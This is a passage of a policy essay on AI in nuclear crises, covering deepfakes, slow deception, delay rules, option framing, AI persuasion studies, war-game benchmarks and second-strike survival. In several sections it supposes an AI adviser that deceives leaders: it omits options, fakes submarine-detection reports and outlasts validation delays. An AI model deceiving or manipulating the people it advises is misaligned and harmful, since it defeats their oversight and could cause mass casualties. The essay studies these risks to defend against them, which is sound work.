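A day without an attack doesn't disprove a false report that a rival is preparing one, because an attack could still come later. Suppose real preparations of the reported kind would lead to an attack after ten days on average. A leader who at first gave the report a 50% chance of being true should still give it about 33% after a week without an attack, and a single new piece of false evidence could raise that to 50% again.

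Some false evidence of this kind is short-lived. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any party to a conflict could now produce realistic audio and video of its opponent's leaders. Dumbacher (2025) describes two early cases in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, a *Foreign Affairs* article. A deepfake in 2022 showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and another in 2023 led people to believe that President Putin had declared full mobilisation. Dumbacher fears that such a video could lead an American leader to mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack.

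During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated alongside synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Nazir and Imtiaz report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. They argue that such material only has to create enough uncertainty to make caution "feel like weakness".

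A single deepfake is more like a technical fault than a sustained deception. The person it depicts can appear and deny it, and anyone can ask to see any airfield it shows. The clip is dangerous only until it is exposed, so a few extra hours would help a great deal. Extra time helps much less when someone keeps adding material that supports the earlier falsehoods.

False intelligence that builds up over weeks is harder to remove, and it can weaken the checks on a later missile warning. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote in their supplement, the American warning command "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Two positive indications were enough for a high-confidence assessment. This was Cold War practice and may have changed, but under such a rule, false intelligence about a rival's plans could supply one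 of the two indications before any alarm sounded.

In the earlier sensor example, each of two independent sensors erred once in 1,000 intervals, and both erred together about once in a million. If intelligence has already supplied one confirmation, an error by either sensor is enough to satisfy the rule, and that happens about once in 500 intervals. The rule would pass about 2,000 times as many false reports, even though the sensors were no less reliable.

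Slow deception also affects a leader's political judgement, which the sceptical commentary in AI Frontiers relies on. A leader who would dismiss a sudden alarm as politically senseless may find the same alarm plausible after a month of reports that the rival's generals consider war inevitable.

Most scenarios that specialists have written are of this slower kind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes three by Herbert Lin of Stanford University, in which AI contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear-armed states send each other. Lin's lecture slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), list the exposure of decision makers to disinformation separately from interference with command systems. Securing those systems would not prevent such disinformation.

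Biased advice in a real crisis may contain no false statement for a checker to find. An AI could describe the rival's forces accurately but omit the most promising diplomatic option or overrate the chance that a strike would succeed. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of responses that neglect creative human solutions. An extra day would give a president time to ask someone else what the list leaves out, but only if someone suspects that an option might be missing.

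The bias may also predate the crisis. Nazir and Imtiaz describe planners who run war games with an AI that rates a pre-emptive strike as the best option in six out of ten simulations, and who then carry that figure into their assessment of real threats. In that case, the people checking the AI's advice may share its error, and more time to decide wouldn't correct it.

An AI could also provoke the other side into taking real threatening action, as in a re-alerting race that begins with false signs of war. Further checking would then only confirm that the activity was real. Leaders would still need the rival's explanation of why it acted, so more time helps if the two governments use it to talk. Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that Washington had a hotline for dialogue with Moscow but none with Beijing.

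States already use falsehoods in nuclear crises without autonomous AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Polina Sinovets's argument that Moscow's "dirty bomb" disinformation campaign in October 2022 risked a war between Russia and NATO. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

### Whether extra time helps the checkers or the deceiver

The best reason to think more time favours the checkers is that more people can join them. If each person who examines a false story has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw, three people in a ten-minute conference will expose it about 14% of the time. Twenty people working over a day will expose it about 64% of the time. The deceiver has to keep the story consistent with everything those people know or can find out. Waiting also keeps the choice open, whereas nobody can recall a missile after launch.

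Dumbacher suggests that policymakers might require time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a nuclear decision, or require presidents to consult congressional leaders before a first strike. She thinks accuracy should come before speed because American forces could retaliate after an attack.

In her account, officials checking a warning may look at satellite images of known military sites, but also at recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. An AI can plant false information in some of these sources far more easily than in a radar system. Officials with an hour to check will consult more sources than officials with five minutes, and each false item they find will look like confirmation. Leaders may also trust what they see on their own phones more than an intelligence assessment.

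Repeated reports can make a deception more convincing. Suppose a leader initially puts the chance that war is coming at one in 1,000, and each new report is twice as likely to appear if war is coming as if it isn't. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 50%. If all ten repeat one falsehood, they should count as a single report and raise it to only 0.2%. An analyst who doesn't know where the reports came from can't tell which calculation to use. Over the weeks, agencies and allied governments cite each other and add more copies, so more time helps the deceiver unless someone traces the reports to their source.

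Dumbacher's less dramatic proposals address this directly. She wants intelligence agencies to track where AI-derived information came from and to tell policymakers in a standard way when data is synthetic. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already discloses when a report's content is machine-generated. Such labels help with an agency's own AI but do less about outside material that nobody has recognised as false. For that material, analysts would have to trace each claim to a person, place or sensor they could check separately.

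More time may also bring more information than anyone can judge. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could contribute to nuclear war without malicious aims, by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. If AI fills an extra hour with hundreds of new reports, the president may understand the situation no better. A malicious system could presumably create the same overload deliberately.

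The delays reformers propose are also short compared with how long a slow deception can last. If investigators would take 30 days on average to expose one, their chance of doing so during a 12-hour delay is less than 2% under the simple model. The chance rises to about 10% with three days and 63% with 30 days. So turning a safety switch in a silo does little against false intelligence that has already gone undetected for weeks. Storing warheads in central depots, which advocates think would take weeks or months to reverse, would do much more. A short delay may still help more than the model implies, because an order to prepare for nuclear war would prompt people to re-examine evidence they had ignored.

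Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" rule, under which warning and command systems would slow down automatically when they received anomalous data. This is a sensible protection against faults, since anomalous data is often the first sign of one, but a good deception would look normal and so wouldn't trigger the delay. A rule that required a delay after any report that might justify a nuclear strike, however normal the data appeared, would cover both cases.

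A patient deceiver can still outlast such a delay if the validation period is fixed, and officials who have found nothing wrong by the end may treat that as proof that the report is true. The rule could instead require a source outside the suspect system to confirm the report before any nuclear strike. A first strike based on false intelligence would then be much harder to justify, and a state retaliating against a real attack could meet the requirement by confirming the explosions on the ground.

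## How people decide under time pressure and machine advice

A rule that makes a leader wait for outside confirmation helps only if the leader is willing to reconsider while waiting. As far as the public record shows, no American president has had to decide whether to retaliate against reported missiles, so the evidence on how people make that decision comes from simulations, surveys and games.

### Playing the president

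Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president. Warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. The participant then has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH. The session ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, and the designers deliberately leave open what happens next.

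Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. Most participants chose to retaliate. In a Guardian reporter's account, reposted by ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said the great majority had picked one of the three options offered and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said people felt they were deciding under uncertainty.

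According to a seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the results cast doubt on whether any president would weigh costs and benefits the way American nuclear planning assumes. But the project's summaries don't give the number of launches or how long people took. They mention one experiment and two controlled observations but don't explain what the experiment varied, so they don't show whether people with 30 minutes, or with a less convincing warning, would have chosen differently. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive, with release set for December 2025, so other researchers may be able to work out some of the missing figures.

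Kütt's account is still some evidence against the idea that a self-confident leader would refuse to believe a sudden alarm, because participants felt uncertain and mostly retaliated anyway. However, people who put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis have little reason to suspect that the attack in the story is false, and they know that nobody will die.

### How the list of options changes the choice

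Advisers can change a decision by changing the list of options, even if they describe every option truthfully. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* traces this research to a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. They asked Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% approved of one that would kill two million.

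Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and three colleagues later offered people a choice of either strike or no strike. More people then chose the strike that would kill 100,000, because it looked better beside the one that would kill two million. Some of them would have refused to strike if they had seen only one nuclear option. Marketers use the same "decoy effect" to sell large buckets of popcorn. Post, who once advised US Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, concluded that just listing different options can raise the chance of nuclear use. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also describes how an otherwise unacceptable option can seem attractive beside another.

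In a survey experiment, Weiner told some people explicitly that they could choose not to launch and gave others only a list of strikes. More people declined to launch when they were given that choice, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes the difference as large, with many people choosing not to launch when they see that option and most choosing some form of retaliation when they don't.

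Part of the high launch rate in the virtual-reality study may therefore come from its list of three strike options. An AI that drafted a president's options could have a similar influence without fabricating information. Weiner recommends that every nuclear briefing include an option not to launch, with the same visual and audio support as the other options. This would be cheap and need no treaty. It would protect best against a deceptive AI if officers fixed the wording in advance, so that the software couldn't remove the option or make it look foolish.

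Respondents in these surveys did not face the time limit of an incoming attack, and the Iran questions concerned starting a nuclear war, not responding to a reported attack. Time pressure might make people rely even more on the list they are given, but the surveys did not test this.

### What AI persuasion experiments add

In a series of experiments, AI systems changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

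The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters studied and practised against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

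The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

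That finding complicates the case for longer decision time, because an AI could make only a few claims in a 30-second briefing but hundreds in an hour-long discussion. More time might help a persuasive AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues limited how much their models could write per message and did not compare shorter and longer conversations. Limiting AI material in a nuclear briefing to a few short statements might remove much of the persuasive advantage they found.

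Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A president would have staff to check such claims, so extra time could still help if the staff used it to check them and the AI added no new ones in the meantime.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. They took no measurements in between, so their data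 can't show whether persuasion would weaken during a delay of six hours or three days.

These tasks are very different from a nuclear briefing. Participants gave opinions on policy or spent a pound, whereas a president would have to judge whether missiles were really coming and might kill millions by getting it wrong. Participants read messages from a stranger, while a president would mostly hear officers speak. Each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiments don't show whether an AI would prevail over a human expert arguing against it. A 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, came closer to that situation by setting hawkish and dovish arguments about nuclear use against each other.

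Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a workshop that was closer to the real setting. Participants, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, then discussed how group dynamics, ambiguity and machine output had shaped their judgement. Such a discussion can suggest how people come to trust a machine too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, but it can't measure how often they do.

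### What language models recommend in war games

Pranay Vaddi suggested in ChinaTalk that language models might also recommend strike options to a president, for instance by ruling out targets that other weapons have already destroyed. Researchers have had models play war games to see what such advice might look like.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran games among invented nations, using AI models that developers have since replaced. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. It also reports that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a game by Lamparth and colleagues about a US-China conflict, which had no nuclear options.

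In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. The sceptical commentary in AI Frontiers treated the same figure as the rate of nuclear use, but Payne reports that actual use was less common. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was rare.

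GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Half the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, some after a losing side had escalated sharply. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

But the deadlines in the games limited how many turns remained before defeat became final, not how long the model had to think, so the games did not test decision time in the sense that matters to a president. The deadlines were closer to the pressure to launch silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of each deadline from the rest of its scenario. Still, his results suggest that a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests might give very different advice when it is told in a briefing that time is running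 out.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test and got less alarming results. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, changed details such as the country being advised, and ran each version five times per model. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

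The two contrasting Claude results came from different versions of the model and different tasks. One task was a single multiple-choice question, and the other was a long contest against an opponent that was also escalating. A single test therefore establishes little, and a government that chose an AI adviser by its score on a multiple-choice question could be surprised by its behaviour in a real crisis.

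The models in the benchmark also often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. In those cases, an aide who wanted a nuclear recommendation might get one by asking again. For three of the models, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by four to eight percentage points when the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

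RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes Leo Keay's use of models to explore how a war might develop. He supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then runs scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, nuclear first use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the conventional fight in a region, rather than when the state itself is about to collapse, and it usually stays limited. Keay says his exercises with human players led to the same conclusion, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he also drew on human exercises to design the simulations. He presents the results as exploratory rather than as predictions.

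If Keay's pattern holds for leaders, false reports of a collapsing front might be more dangerous than false reports of an invasion of the homeland. But none of these games shows what a leader would do. The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their questions don't approximate how officials would use a model. The games also don't test a model that deceives the person it advises. In Payne's games, models often announced one action and took a more aggressive one, but they were deceiving an opponent in a contest that allowed it.

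### An experiment on time and deception together

In both the human surveys and the model tests, nuclear choices were less stable than deterrence theory assumes. People changed their answers when the list of options changed, and models changed theirs when the question was reworded or repeated. The persuasion experiments showed that a large volume of claims can shift opinion whether or not the claims are true. None of these studies reports varying decision time and deliberate deception together, which would be the most direct test of longer decision time as a defence against AI.

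An experiment could show most participants a false warning of attack. Half of them would have six minutes to decide, and the other half would have an hour. Within each group, half would get a warning caused by a technical fault that checking could expose. The rest would get a warning from a deceiver that changed its story as participants asked questions. Other participants would need to face a real attack in the scenario, because otherwise the experiment would reward people who never launch.

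The delay model in the previous section predicts that the extra time would prevent many launches in the fault groups and few in the deception groups. If the extra time helped both equally, the model would be too pessimistic about people's ability to expose a deception. If launches increased in the deception groups, the deceiver would be using the hour better than the people checking its claims.

The numbers needed are manageable. Suppose 80% of people would launch after six minutes, and an hour would lower this to 60% for faults but leave it at 80% for deceptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups would need about

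(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 0.2² ≈ 141 people,

or about 560 in all, not counting those who face a real attack. Each number in the second bracket is one group's launch rate multiplied by the share who don't launch, and 0.2 is the difference to be detected.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more members of the public than that. Finding hundreds of officials would be harder, but some politicians take part in such research. National Affairs' *Credible threats* describes survey experiments in which British members of parliament judged automated nuclear threats. The researchers would also have to build an AI that is good at convincing people that a false attack is real, and keep it secure. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because others could use them to train more persuasive systems.

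Another group could be required to wait until after the predicted impact, which would test ride-out directly. A further group could need a second participant's agreement, with half the pairs sharing one briefing and half receiving separate ones. Comparing the two sets of pairs would show how much of the protection from requiring two people to agree depends on independent information.

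## Whether retaliatory forces would survive the wait

A government that waits for a reported attack to land will lose whatever the attack destroys if the report is true, a risk that people in an experiment don't face. Every proposal to wait therefore depends on the survival of a second-strike force and of the leaders and communications needed to order its use. An attacker that expects all of these to survive gains little from knowing that its victim will wait.

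### What the United States would have left

If Russia fired two warheads at each of the 400 American silos that contain missiles, and each warhead had an 80% chance of destroying its target, a silo would have a 4% chance of surviving both (0.2 × 0.2). About 16 missiles would remain, with one warhead each.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 80% chance that a single warhead destroys a silo. At 90% only four silos would survive, and at 50% a hundred would. The Heritage Foundation calls the silos highly survivable against all but multiple strikes from high-yield warheads, which suggests the chance is lower than 80%. Russia could also use more warheads. At 80%, three warheads per silo would leave about three missiles instead of 16. The New START treaty, which limited US and Russian deployed weapons, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could in theory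 enlarge its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, though changing the warheads on every land-based missile might take several years.

Such an attack would use up much of Russia's force. Aiming two warheads at each silo and each of the 45 launch control centres would take 890 warheads, and Russia has about 892 deployed on its land-based missiles.

In the latest Nuclear Notebook on American forces, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten missile submarines are at sea, carrying an average of about 90 warheads each. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives the same range for the number of submarines. That makes 720 to 900 warheads at sea, at least 45 times the 16 left in silos. Only four or five of the submarines are on "hard alert", and the others would need hours or days to get ready, but that delay matters little if the president has chosen to wait.

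The 1997 proposal by Blair and colleagues would have left up to 576 warheads at sea, on six submarines with 24 missiles each and four warheads per missile. They considered this ample to deter any nuclear attacker. Even the lower estimate of the number at sea today is a quarter larger than that.

If the United States rode out the attack, it would lose about 384 silo missiles, which carry roughly a third of the warheads it has in silos and at sea. That loss would be serious, but hundreds of warheads would remain for retaliation.

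An attacker would therefore have to destroy the submarines too. The table shows the attacker's chance of sinking every submarine at sea if it had to find each one separately.

| Boats at sea | 10% chance of sinking each | 50% chance of sinking each | 90% chance of sinking each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.4% | 43% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Eight boats might be little safer than one if their chances of being found are linked. A detection method that worked against one boat would probably work against others of the same design.

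### Whether anyone could give the order

Surviving warheads are useful only if an order reaches them, and a failure of command affects every submarine at once. If an order had a 50% chance of ever getting through, the attacker would face even odds of retaliation by more than 700 warheads or by none. That would be a terrible gamble for the attacker, but it would hardly reassure a president who expected to die in the first minutes.

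If the American command network collapsed soon after a first strike, as Blair expected, the submarines would give a surviving government time to rebuild it. According to Kristensen and colleagues, patrols last 77 days on average, and one lasted 140. A boat halfway through an average patrol could wait more than five weeks for orders without extending its patrol. An attacker would have to be confident that no surviving leader could reach the boat in that time.

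Russia has prepared for the loss of its usual communication links. Kristensen and colleagues describe a missile regiment at Yurya whose Sirena-M missiles carry no nuclear warheads and are believed to transmit launch codes as a backup. China's command is highly centralised, and its forces act on formal orders from the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. China's leaders therefore have particular reason to fear an attack on the capital, however many missiles they have hidden.

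### Why other states may not be able to wait as safely

Russia has 13 missile submarines. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that two are usually in maintenance and that the other 11 carry about 704 deployed warheads, or about 64 per boat. The number on patrol is uncertain. In 1997 it was typically two, and two boats today would carry about 128 warheads.

Russia has about 324 land-based nuclear-armed missiles. If the United States aimed two warheads at each, and each warhead had the same 80% chance of success, about 13 missiles carrying 36 warheads would survive. This estimate is generous to Russia, because a mobile missile parked in its garage is easier to destroy than one in a silo. The attack would use 648 warheads, about half of those deployed on American ballistic missiles. Blair and colleagues reported in 1997 that the Russian General Staff feared only "tens" of missiles could respond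 after a systematic American attack. On these assumptions, that fear would still be reasonable.

If it waited, Russia would then lose about 84% of the warheads it has on land-based missiles and on two submarines at sea, compared with about a third for the United States. The 164 surviving Russian warheads could still devastate American cities. But if the United States also sank both submarines, Russia would have only the 36 warheads left on land. It could preserve more by dispersing mobile missiles. Two regiments, each with nine Yars missiles carrying up to three warheads apiece, would add as many as 54 warheads.

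The stronger country can also make waiting safer for the weaker one. Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to withdraw the weapons best able to destroy Russian silos and command posts, including 400 W88 submarine warheads. The United States has since improved these weapons instead. According to American budget documents quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the latest upgrade of the submarine missile added "hard target kill capability". If an American president advised Moscow to wait, Russian generals could reasonably ask why Washington keeps improving the weapons that make waiting dangerous.

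China has fewer launch-ready missiles to lose in a first strike, since it stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China doesn't need to keep its nuclear forces on alert in peacetime to have a credible deterrent. They write that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. The new silos also help, because an attacker would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of the 320 silos in the northern fields, and it might not know which ones contained missiles.

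But a hidden launcher can retaliate only if it has a warhead, and China keeps most of its warheads in regional depots and a central facility in the Qinling mountains. Special units would move them by road and rail. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads. China's ability to wait through an attack would then depend on how it responded to strategic warning, and a false warning could lead it to arm its missiles for no reason.

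China can rely only partly on its submarines to retaliate after an attack. It has six, each with 12 missiles, and they patrol intermittently. Chinascope reports that they stay largely in the South China Sea, and that boats heading for the open Pacific must pass through straits full of sensors. A 2021 exercise described by Kristensen and colleagues suggests how vulnerable launchers can create pressure to fire early. When instructors told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from reports whether the unit's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

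Pakistan's and North Korea's forces are harder to assess because public information about them is, according to Kristensen and colleagues, even scarcer than information about China's. Both countries rely heavily on land-based missiles and face opponents with much stronger conventional forces. A state with 50 mobile launchers and no missile submarines would have five launchers left if an attacker found and destroyed 90% of them, and only one if the attacker destroyed 98%. Missile defences might then intercept whatever that last launcher fired. A small improvement in the attacker's sensors could therefore remove the state's ability to retaliate.

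| State | Weapons likely to survive | Main danger in waiting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 720 to 900 warheads at sea and about 16 in silos | Losing the ability to send orders |
| Russia | About 164 warheads, if two submarines are at sea | Losing those two submarines |
| China | Some launchers in tunnels, perhaps a submarine | Losing warheads before they reach the launchers |
| Pakistan | Some mobile missiles; no missile submarines | An attack before it has armed and dispersed its missiles |
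| North Korea | Some hidden mobile launchers | Losing its leader or nearly all its launchers |

A North Korean leader might therefore regard advice to wait as reckless, even if it suited the United States. But launching early is also dangerous for a weak state, because firing on a false warning would start a war it could hardly survive. Better tunnels, wider dispersal and a protected command post would make waiting less dangerous without making a mistaken launch easier.

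### The case that submarines and mobile missiles will become visible

All these estimates would change if attackers learned to find hidden weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press gave the best-known argument that this is happening. States have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate missiles were defeating hardening, and that better sensors and faster data processing were making weapons harder to hide. They concluded that nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy, though some states' forces were much more exposed than others.

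AI might speed up the search for launchers and submarines by picking out faint signals in more data than people could examine. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today. An attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the missiles inside are launched. But the article argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

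Half of that explanation for today's stability depends on prompt launch. A state that decides to ride out an attack can't protect its silo missiles by launching them before they are hit, so it relies more on keeping other weapons hidden. If Lieber and Press are right, waiting becomes more dangerous as sensors improve.

Other recent writers treat the survival of these forces as the central question about AI and deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, will break the deterrence that has helped prevent war between superpowers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI's power to give one country total dominance will remain limited as long as its rivals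 can still retaliate, according to a summary by the host, Rodriguez. Horowitz (2026) thinks AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

### Reasons to doubt it

LawAI describes submarines as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean, hundreds of feet below the surface. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which fades with distance and mixes with the noise of ships, waves and animals. AI can find patterns in recorded sound, but it can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

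If a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of sea, an area about the size of Canada, a sensor able to detect it from 10 kilometres away would cover 314 square kilometres, and covering the whole area would take about 32,000 sensors. At a range of 50 kilometres, about 1,300 would be enough. Even modest improvements in range would greatly reduce the number needed, so whether submarines could stay hidden isn't settled. But the American submarine-launched missile can fly more than 12,000 kilometres, which gives a submarine a huge area to hide in.

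False detections are another obstacle to finding submarines. If the sensors recorded a million suspicious sounds a day and an AI wrongly identified one in 1,000 as a missile submarine, searchers would have to sort through 1,000 false contacts a day to find at most ten American boats. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would leave about one false contact a day. AI could help an attacker most by reducing this error rate, provided it had enough genuine recordings of the boats to learn from.

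An attacker would also have to keep track of a submarine after finding it. A day after the attacker lost contact, a boat moving at five knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres. To disarm the United States, an attacker would have to track eight to ten boats at the same time and sink them before any could respond. If it could track each of eight boats 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would be tracking all eight at once only 43% of the time.

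Mobile missiles are easier to see, but their owners can hide them in tunnels, move them under cloud or use decoys. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five mobile-missile divisions, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites. Finding mobile missiles also looks harder in practice than in theory. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos in its new fields, yet Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading when they searched images from several commercial satellite companies. Governments have better satellites, but those silos are also easier to monitor than mobile missiles because they stay in known locations.

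New technology can also help a country protect its retaliatory forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the same technologies that encourage pre-emption may let adversaries restore the balance, though it admits that it isn't yet fully clear how. The United States is already building Columbia-class submarines, which will use an electric motor in place of noisier mechanical gears.

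Delays in building new submarines may be a more immediate problem than an enemy's ability to detect them. Kristensen and colleagues report that the first new submarine is 17 months late and might not arrive until March 2029. If the Navy extends the life of only one older submarine, the operational fleet will fall below 12 for about three years, which could reduce the number at sea.

American submarines in the open ocean look secure for now. Chinese submarines have less room to hide because they are confined to a smaller sea, and a few dozen launchers in a small country could become vulnerable much sooner. AI-assisted research might eventually produce a sensor that nobody has foreseen, so the physical limits on detection don't guarantee that submarines will stay hidden into the 2030s.

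### False reports that the submarines have been found

Leaders act on what they believe about the submarines, and an AI might change that belief without finding any of them. Suppose it convinced an American president that Russia knew the position of every submarine at sea. The president would then expect to lose about 99% of the warheads in silos and at sea by waiting, instead of about a third, because only the 16 surviving silo missiles would be left. The pressure to launch on warning would return even though the weapons were as safe as before.

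A false claim that a rival can track submarines would be difficult to disprove quickly. A rival that had learned to do so would keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence would count for little. Submarines on patrol also avoid transmitting, so headquarters can't simply ask them all whether anyone is following them. Respected specialists have warned for years that sensors and AI might expose submarines, which would make a fabricated breakthrough more believable.

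Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private reports on Chinese forces sometimes build on each other's estimates without readers knowing it, creating an "echo chamber". A false claim about submarine detection could spread in the same way, and could become even more believable because it appears in several reports.

A leader may also come to doubt that the weapons would work. In early 2024 the press reported US intelligence findings that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that didn't work properly. Satellites later photographed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably for repairs. Because faults like these are real, Chinese leaders could not dismiss a fabricated report of new ones. An AI could similarly persuade a government that its communications were about to fail and that it had to order a launch while it still could.

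An AI adviser might also deceive a leader in the opposite way, by saying that the *rival's* submarines had been found and that a first strike would meet little retaliation. In the earlier re-alerting game, false advice that cut the expected loss from 90 to 5 would lower the suspicion needed for a first strike from about 95% to about 10%. The rival might still be able to retaliate in full, but the leader would discover this only after striking.

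Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make China's leaders less worried about its survival and less likely to overreact. That might make them less likely to believe a false claim that their forces are vulnerable, though rivals could respond by building more weapons. Testing the claim is cheaper. If a report includes supposed submarine positions, a navy can compare them with its own patrol records. It can also change a boat's route and see whether the reported positions change with it. Both checks work best before a crisis, since some records may be available only when a boat returns.

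People who don't rely on the warning systems could also tell presidents, before any crisis, roughly how many warheads would survive an attack. If a rival found and sank one of eight submarines at sea, the number of warheads there would fall from 720 to 630. To restore the full pressure to launch early, an AI would have to convince the president that a rival had found nearly all the submarines and could sink them at the same time.

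## Whether faster missiles and conventional strikes take back the time gained

A rival can shorten a leader's decision time without anyone changing the alert status of a missile. For a leader who plans to launch before the enemy's weapons land, decision time is roughly

*D* = *W* − *L*,

where *W* is the time left before impact when a trusted warning arrives, and *L* is the time needed to send the order and launch. High alert keeps *L* down to five or ten minutes. But *W* depends largely on the rival, which chooses where to base its missiles and what path they fly.

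### Why a glide vehicle shortens the warning

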